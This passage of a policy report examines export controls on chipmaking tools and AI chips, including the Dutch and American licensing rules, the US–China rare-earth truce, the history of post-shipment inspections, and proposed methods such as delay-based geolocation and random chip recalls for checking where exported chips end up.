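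Two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, caused a dispute over which government should license their export. ASML at first needed American licences to sell them. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, the Dutch government began requiring its own licence instead on 7 September 2024. This brought Dutch rules closer to American ones but returned licensing decisions to the Dutch government.

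Days later, the Dutch government confirmed that ASML also needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it has already sold, according to Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China*. The government can therefore legally block these parts and updates, but it seems to have made little use of that power. In November 2025, McGuire told Congress that allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei factories.

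His testimony compares the American and allied rules as follows.

| What the rules cover | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools for any buyer in China | Blocked | Largely blocked, except for some DUV machines |
| Ordinary tools for advanced Chinese factories | Blocked | Mostly allowed |
| Servicing at those factories | Banned for Americans | Mostly allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of them | Mostly allowed |

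The allies agreed to withhold most of the best machines but resisted cutting off whole factories. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American companies could not supply, according to a House committee report that McGuire cites. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. American toolmakers could reasonably complain that they had lost orders to competitors in allied countries.

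However, the three largest US toolmakers also sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that some Chinese companies acted as substitutes for restricted ones and could buy American tools until the United States listed them too.

Fear of Chinese retaliation also made Japan cautious about the American request. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened to retaliate economically if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals needed for car production.

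The United States could have overridden the Netherlands and Japan. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended American controls to foreign tools with any American content, but exempted 33 countries, including these two allies, while it continued to negotiate.

### Would a servicing ban work?

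Members of both parties in Congress want to end that restraint. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent restrictions, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that if diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself. It would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese factories, and would normally refuse those licences.

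The Dutch government has called the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable" and prefers to judge each licence application separately. On 25 November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that he was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. The same day, a spokeswoman for one of the bill's sponsors said she expected it to be part of the annual defence bill.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 percent in 2025. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be nearly €5 billion, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that ASML is usually said to earn from servicing in China. Dassen's figure presumably includes lost sales of machines that customers would no longer buy if ASML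 could not maintain them.

Dassen also argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines. The Chinese government had decided to replace foreign equipment long before the allies acted. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists earlier Chinese targets, including making immersion DUV machines at home before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Dassen's argument is still partly persuasive, because a servicing ban might make chipmakers buy inferior Chinese machines, which a government target does not.

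Chinese toolmakers cannot yet fill the gap. The Russian technology site CNews, citing *The Information*, reports that China planned to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even the 2027 figure is less than a quarter of what Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024. The bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years. The threat to withhold servicing is therefore strong now but likely to weaken, which is an argument for acting soon.

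The opponents' best argument is that a ban would be hard to reverse and might not work. Chinese memory-chip makers have already stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Engineers could take some apart for spares or to copy the design. Third-party repairers might keep machines running. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* points out that officials would struggle to tell an ordinary replacement part from an upgrade. Beijing has also adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so China could punish ASML for obeying American law.

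A blanket ban would also give Chinese factories no reason to behave better. The Netherlands could instead let ASML service a DUV machine only while its owner used it for older kinds of chip. ASML's engineers might notice a breach, and the owner would risk losing the servicing. But the American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC has tested making much more advanced chips on a machine designed for older ones, so ASML and the Dutch government would need to be willing to stop servicing SMIC's machines, even though it is one of ASML's large customers.

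### The Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also make chips in China. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted their plants, at first for a year. In 2023 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix standing permission, as "validated end users", to receive approved American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. South Korea's government had lobbied for this and announced the decision.

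Separately, the 2022 CHIPS Act generally barred companies that took subsidies for American factories from expanding their advanced capacity in China by more than 5 percent over ten years. South Korea asked Washington to double the limit, but the final rule kept it at 5 percent, and all three companies accepted subsidies.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would revoke the South Korean companies' standing permissions at the end of the year, calling them a "Biden-era loophole". It soon did the same to TSMC. The department said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. It did not accuse the companies of breaking any condition.

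After the revocation, Tom's Hardware's *Intel, Samsung and SK hynix hit by another abrupt US policy change* predicted that without new tools the factories would fall behind the companies' South Korean plants and lose their commercial appeal within several years. An analyst quoted by the Californian broadcaster KEYT thought the United States ultimately wanted the companies to build memory factories there.

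South Korea's government responded by telling the Commerce Department that global chip supplies depended on the plants running smoothly. It had a reasonable case, since the plants make a large share of the two companies' memory chips. In December the United States approved equipment shipments for 2026 under annual licences, as Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* (2025) reports. TSMC received a similar licence. These licences limit how much suppliers can ship.

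South Korea thus kept its factories supplied but lost the assurance that supply would continue. Like a separate licence for each load of reactor fuel, an annual licence lets the United States threaten to withhold the next approval. The companies therefore have reason to buy equipment while they still can. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that both companies were spending more on equipment to upgrade existing lines in China through 2027. NAND is memory that keeps data without power. If some of that equipment is American, the Commerce Department is applying its rule against upgrades less strictly than it announced.

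SK Hynix has tried to trade investment in America for looser export conditions. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip factories in New York State and argues that it needs to earn more from its plant in Dalian, China, to pay for them. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, appeared excited about the New York factories, but in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade production in China.

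By early November the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the Dalian expansion, and was negotiating a separate licence for the plant's upkeep in 2027. Solidigm also needed the Treasury to waive limits on American investment in China, but the Treasury was waiting for Commerce to decide. A federal tax credit that would help pay for the New York factories was due to expire at the end of the year.

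The dispute shows how a commercial condition can undermine a security one. The same department is responsible for both attracting chip factories to the United States and keeping American tools from expanding production in China, and SK Hynix has linked the two goals. The title of Lee (2026), *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, states the South Korean case. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, so they have more bargaining power than a typical buyer of American equipment.

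### China's conditions on rare earths

China controls a different part of the supply chain. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced higher tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and magnets containing them, to any country.

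The Chinese system resembles the American one. An exporter has to submit documents that identify the end user and the intended use. Under China's 2020 Export Control Law, the foreign user must also give an end-use assurance, promising not to change that use or pass the item to anyone else without Beijing's consent.

The licences caused trouble quickly because a factory uses up magnets with every product it makes. Ford halted production at a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 for lack of magnets. A chip factory might keep going for a year after losing its maintenance engineers, longer than a car plant could with a few weeks of magnets in stock.

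China went further on 9 October 2025. It planned to require licences for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value, a threshold reported in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). An immersion DUV machine sells for close to $90 million, so the threshold would be

0.001 × $90,000,000 = $90,000

ASML could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a Dutch machine with $90,000 of covered Chinese material to a factory in Taiwan or Arizona. Chinese officials would normally have refused sales to military users and would have judged sales for making advanced chips case by case.

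The United States already claimed similar authority over foreign machines with American content, so Washington could not easily object in principle. China's foreign-goods rule would have been difficult to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell where the metal in a finished magnet came from. But a foreign manufacturer that ignored the rule would have risked losing its next delivery of magnets. China suspended the rule before it took effect, so it never tested whether it could enforce it this way.

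China had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply, which suggests that traders were getting around the ban by sending Chinese metal through other countries. American officials face the same problem with the resale of AI chips.

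### The affiliates rule and the truce

China announced its October controls ten days after the United States issued the Affiliates Rule. American restrictions had normally applied only to companies named on a list, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Stakes are added together, so the restrictions cover a company if two companies on the Entity List own 30 and 20 percent of it. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the test is ownership rather than control, so a listed company could hold 49 percent and appoint most of the board without automatically triggering the rule.

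This mattered for chipmaking equipment because new SMIC factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin were not on the Entity List, according to McGuire's testimony. The testimony also claims there is evidence that they were working on more advanced chips than they publicly described. The Affiliates Rule would have covered any of these factories in which SMIC or other listed parties owned at least half.

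Trump responded to the October controls by threatening a further 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software to China. He and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes the central exchange, in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Reuters' *China Suspends Ban on Exports of Gallium, Germanium, Antimony to US* (2025) reported.

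These suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on 24 September that the truce would last two months longer, and both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November. *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, gives the American dates, and Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the Chinese ones. China separately extended the suspension of its metals ban later in November.

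| Measure | Issued | Original end of suspension | New end of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's expanded rare-earth controls | 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 3 December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The truce left the older controls in place, both the US Entity List and China's April 2025 licensing system. Bonnie Glaser, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still prohibits exports of the three metals to American military users. A US defence contractor therefore cannot buy Chinese gallium for a radar, although a civilian manufacturer can.

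China got more from its threat than most suppliers in this history. The United States had said the Affiliates Rule would close a loophole, and that loophole had not changed by November 2025. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for extending the suspension. The truce may also help explain the 13-month halt in additions to the Entity List.

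The United States still took some action in 2026, when it sent letters to three American toolmakers telling them to halt some shipments to factories run by Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, according to BTW Media. Washington can send such letters without an ally's consent or a published rule, but they bind only American suppliers.

China's leverage may fade as other countries build mines and refineries, though that takes years. Customers that fear another cut-off have good reason to pay for these projects, just as Chinese chipmakers have reason to pay for domestic lithography machines. Beijing has likewise limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to avoid depending on them.

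The extension left negotiators little time. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the Affiliates Rule and the expanded rare-earth controls could return.

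## Can anyone check what happens after delivery?

Inspectors can usually find out whether an item is still where the buyer promised to keep it, provided the host government admits them. Finding out what the buyer does with it is much harder. Most items are never inspected. From 2000 to 2002, American officials checked about 6 percent of the dual-use licences they approved for countries of concern.

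### Norway's heavy water

In 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel about 20 tonnes of heavy water, enough to start a reactor that runs on natural uranium. Israel promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, and Norway got the right to inspect it. The heavy water went to the reactor at Dimona, which is widely believed to have made the plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons.

Norway apparently used its right to inspect only once, in 1961, when the reactor was unfinished and the heavy water was still in storage. That visit could show only that Israel had not yet used the heavy water. Norwegian officials did not press for another inspection until the late 1980s, after Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, had given a British newspaper photographs and details of plutonium production there.

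Israel refused the new request. In 1988 negotiators agreed on a limited inspection, but Norwegian parliamentarians thought it inadequate. The two governments settled in 1990, when Israel agreed to sell back about 10.5 tonnes of heavy water. A reactor loses only a little heavy water each year, so some was still left to return after three decades. But Norway never established what the reactor had made, and any plutonium stayed in Israel.

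### Machine tools for a missile factory

In the early 1990s the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, that had built aircraft and missiles for the US military. It sold surplus equipment to CATIC, a Chinese state aerospace company. Nineteen of the machine tools needed individual export licences, according to *Manufacturing Processes*, part of a House Select Committee investigation into Chinese acquisition of American technology. The Commerce Department approved the export on 14 September 1994.

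TIME reported that the licences allowed CATIC to use the machines only for commercial aircraft and only at a specific location. That location was a machining centre CATIC planned to set up in Beijing, which never opened. Some of the machines went instead to a factory in Nanchang that made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reports that a Commerce investigation concluded in late 1995 that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" the rules.

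McDonnell Douglas discovered the diversion itself within months of the $5 million sale and voluntarily reported it. GAO found that Commerce's enforcement office then took six months to open a formal investigation. The condition was clear and the breach was easy to recognise, so the delay had little to do with detection.

In 1999, prosecutors charged both CATIC and McDonnell Douglas, which they accused of misleading officials about the Beijing site. The cases ended in 2001, seven years after the sale. A CATIC subsidiary paid more than $2 million and McDonnell Douglas paid about $2.1 million, which together came close to the price of the machines.

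### How often officials look

The American figures measure slightly different things, but the share of exports that officials check has usually been small.

| Period | What the total covers | Checks | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1991–92 | Nuclear-related dual-use licences | 56 | 8,370 | 0.7% |
| November 1997 to November 1998 | Fast computers sent to countries such as China, India and Russia | 104 | 390 | 27% |
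| Fiscal 2000–02 | Dual-use licences for countries of concern | 428 | 7,680 | 5.6% |
| Fiscal 2023 | Licence applications of all kinds | about 1,500 | about 38,000 | about 4% |

The 2023 count includes visits before shipment and visits to buyers who needed no licence, so officials saw less than 4 percent of licensed goods after delivery.

The computer figure is the highest because Congress had ordered a visit to every machine. GAO reported that 187 of the 286 computers officials had not verified were in China. China did not allow such visits before an arrangement in June 1998, and Commerce thought it pointless to ask about computers that had arrived earlier. All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished one found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

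A favourable result did not always confirm where an item was. Officials rated 82 percent of the 428 checks from 2000 to 2002 favourable, but GAO's 2004 study of the reports on all of them found that in 62 of the favourable cases, about one in six, no agent had seen the item. For example, agents visited a Russian company that had bought thermal cameras for demonstrations and found that all but one of the cameras were out in the field. They accepted the company's account of the rest.

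Commerce and the other agencies had attached conditions to 99 percent of the licences, but only five of the 25 companies GAO contacted had a copy of their conditions. When asked for its conditions, one Indian company produced the sales contract. Many buyers may therefore have been complying only by chance. Nine companies reported that the American visitors had not asked about compliance.

Technical expertise made a difference. In February 2003 Commerce gave a team of engineers a day's training on a chipmaking tool and sent them to examine it in China, where they confirmed that the owner was complying with the conditions. Most of the ordinary agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics or telecommunications, although those and a few other fields neglected in training accounted for 89 percent of the checks.

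Host governments also limit inspections. GAO reported in 1994 that India's agreement with Washington restricted them and that Germany made American officials rely on its customs service for visits after delivery. China capped the number of visits each year. In 2007 the United States began letting approved Chinese companies receive some goods, including chipmaking equipment, without individual licences, on the understanding that American officials could inspect them. A year later the two governments had still not agreed on how to conduct the inspections, according to eWeek.

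BIS has since increased the consequences of refusal. Under an October 2022 policy, a company whose government blocks a check for 60 days can go on a public list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. That December, BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the unverified list after China let checks go ahead, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had blocked them. China still had a good deal of American trade to protect, much more than Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine.

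BIS has only about a dozen officers posted abroad to arrange these visits. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, which would help, but BIS would still be checking a small sample.

### What can an inspector infer?

IAEA inspectors start with a balance sheet. If a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 82, 8 kilograms are missing, roughly enough for one bomb. In practice, the result is less certain because measurement errors at a large plant can add up to several kilograms.

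Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are discrete units with their own serial numbers, but the count is less useful. Plutonium in a safeguarded store cannot also be in a weapon, whereas a chip can stay in its approved rack all year while a military laboratory uses it over the internet. The trained model can then leave the building as a file, without changing how the chip looks.

IAEA inspectors and American export officers also have different legal positions. IAEA staff enter under an agreement with the government, which in most countries provides for full-scope safeguards. An American export officer usually has a licence for one shipment to one company, and needs the host country's cooperation to see it. The United States did negotiate rights to inspect supercomputers, but by 1994 it had verified compliance with a computer security plan only once, in India, after allegations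 of tampering. Officials found no conclusive evidence of tampering but still revised the security measures.

Even the nuclear system failed when inspectors looked only at what a government had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites. The agency now draws on a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors would face the same problem if a company showed them one properly run data centre and kept diverted chips in another.

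### Ten ways to check a chip

Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is the most detailed recent survey of what could be done soon. They chose ten methods that they think governments or companies could introduce within about a year. Six check a chip's location, two its user and two its use.

| Checks | Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
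|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Trace shipping papers | Relatively established | Low | Forgery, and long chains of resellers |
| Location | Visit the data centre | Established | High | Needs many staff |
| Location | Install fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Faked video |
| Location | Direct a live video tour | Relatively established | Medium | Faked video |
| Location | Recall randomly chosen chips | Novel | High | Needs a register of owners and secure storage |
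| Location | Measure signal delay | Novel | High | Works only once chips are running |
| User | Research the buyer's owners | Established | Medium | Happens before the sale, with incomplete data |
| User | Audit the exporter's research | Relatively established | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out |
| Use | Compare declared use with the buyer's business | Relatively established | Low | Plausible front companies |
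| Use | Audit computing power sold by cloud companies | Novel | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

The authors based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. Some look generous. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would struggle to evade the method, yet the authors acknowledge that such a buyer could distort signal delays. Neither method for checking use has a high rating.

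Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men had non-working replica servers, with labels and serial numbers, to show inspectors, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works and check the identity of whoever shows them round.

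Random recalls would let BIS check for missing chips without sending inspectors to the data centre. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office. If an owner of 2,000 chips had secretly sold 200 of them and BIS asked for 20, BIS would have about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one that had been sold. The chance of picking none is about 0.9 to the 20th power, or 12 percent. The burden would be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year, which would be nine chips a year in a fleet of 2,000.

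An audit of cloud computing would measure how much work a customer's chips had done:

operations = peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a customer rents 1,000 of them for 30 days and uses 40 percent of their capacity, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could compare that total with a legal limit but could not tell what the calculations were for, as with the British computers at Serpukhov. Avellar and Grunewald also note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power, so a customer could stay well under any limit.

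Their survey predates the November 2026 rule on remote computing, which has made such audits more useful.

### Measuring distance by delay

The delay method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a short message, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since it has to go there and back, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of total delay.

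Suppose a company claims to have installed its chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore. If a chip replies in 5 milliseconds, then

5 × 100 = 500 kilometres

is the farthest it can be by fibre. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even a signal travelling at the full speed of light, as radio does, would need about 13. The chip is therefore not in China.

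A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested connection. The method can prove only that a chip is near a server, so BIS would need servers close to every large data centre and would have to treat slow replies as a reason to investigate.

The method assumes that the right chip is responding and that nobody has interfered with the server or the connection. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The upper estimate for running the servers equals about 15 minutes of sales for Nvidia's data-centre business at its recent rate.

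A chip in a box cannot reply at all. Delay checks would have revealed nothing about the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, days after the Super Micro charges. Eastland reports that it, like the AI Overwatch Act, was due to go into the annual defence bill but was not yet law.

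Accounts of the bill differ on whether it requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, lists location verification among its main provisions. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it does not force companies to install tracking or a remote off switch. They differ because the committee's text gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one.

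In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise, so a buyer could prepare for it. She is a blogger without legal training, but her point is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring audits at short notice. Commerce could also weaken the requirement, since the secretary may waive some of the rules, after consulting other agencies, if they would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea.

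Nvidia's position has shifted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

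Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report the location of processors for American government audits. Nvidia made the announcement days before its chief executive faced the Senate, when a voluntary scheme might still have influenced the final text. The requirement does not appear to cover other customers, such as a bank with its own servers.

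### Fear of hidden access

Buyers may reject a chip that reports to a foreign government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks (hidden ways to track or control a chip) in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or off switches and argued that building them in would help hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence and had a commercial motive, since Chinese officials were steering companies towards domestic chips. But a buyer cannot easily confirm that a location-reporting feature can do nothing else.

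The objection is stronger against limits enforced by the chip itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding a small "guarantee processor" that could prove what the main chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A supplier could then check use as well as location. They expect governments to worry that the designers planted weaknesses, and point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency did so in two encryption standards.

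They suggest several ways to build trust. Rival governments could review an existing design line by line or develop a new one together. Or each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only if both agreed, so a back door in just one processor would not be enough. Inspectors could also take random chips apart. If they examined one in every 1,000 chips and a cheat had slipped in 1,000 altered ones, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one.

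These ideas depend on a degree of cooperation that the United States and China have not shown over the H20 or the H200. The ideas are also years from use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty were the least developed. Today's chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Work begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, would therefore lead to widespread use between late 2031 and 2034.

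Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the principle behind the IAEA's seals and cameras. This standard is more realistic, but it only helps if someone responds to the evidence.

### After a bad report

Commerce often responded weakly to its own inspectors' findings. Between fiscal 2000 and 2002 its officials reported 81 unfavourable checks worldwide, and the department put 53 companies on an internal watch list. The list was secret, so other exporters could not learn from it, and a company on it could still get licences. Officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check, and one senior official described an unfavourable result as the opinion of two individuals.

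Commerce replied that GAO expected too much of these visits. Commerce was partly right, because an empty address is only a lead and does not prove a crime. But the department did not need proof of a crime to refuse the next licence.

As the earlier model suggests, better tracking of chips would do little to deter buyers if officials hesitated to use what it revealed.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Credible reports would have to trigger a formal investigation within 60 days. The House had not yet voted on the bill when the Senate sent it over.

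A 60-day deadline would have shortened the wait after McDonnell Douglas reported its missing machine tools. It would have made no difference in the Megaspeed case, because the investigation was opened long before Commerce acted.
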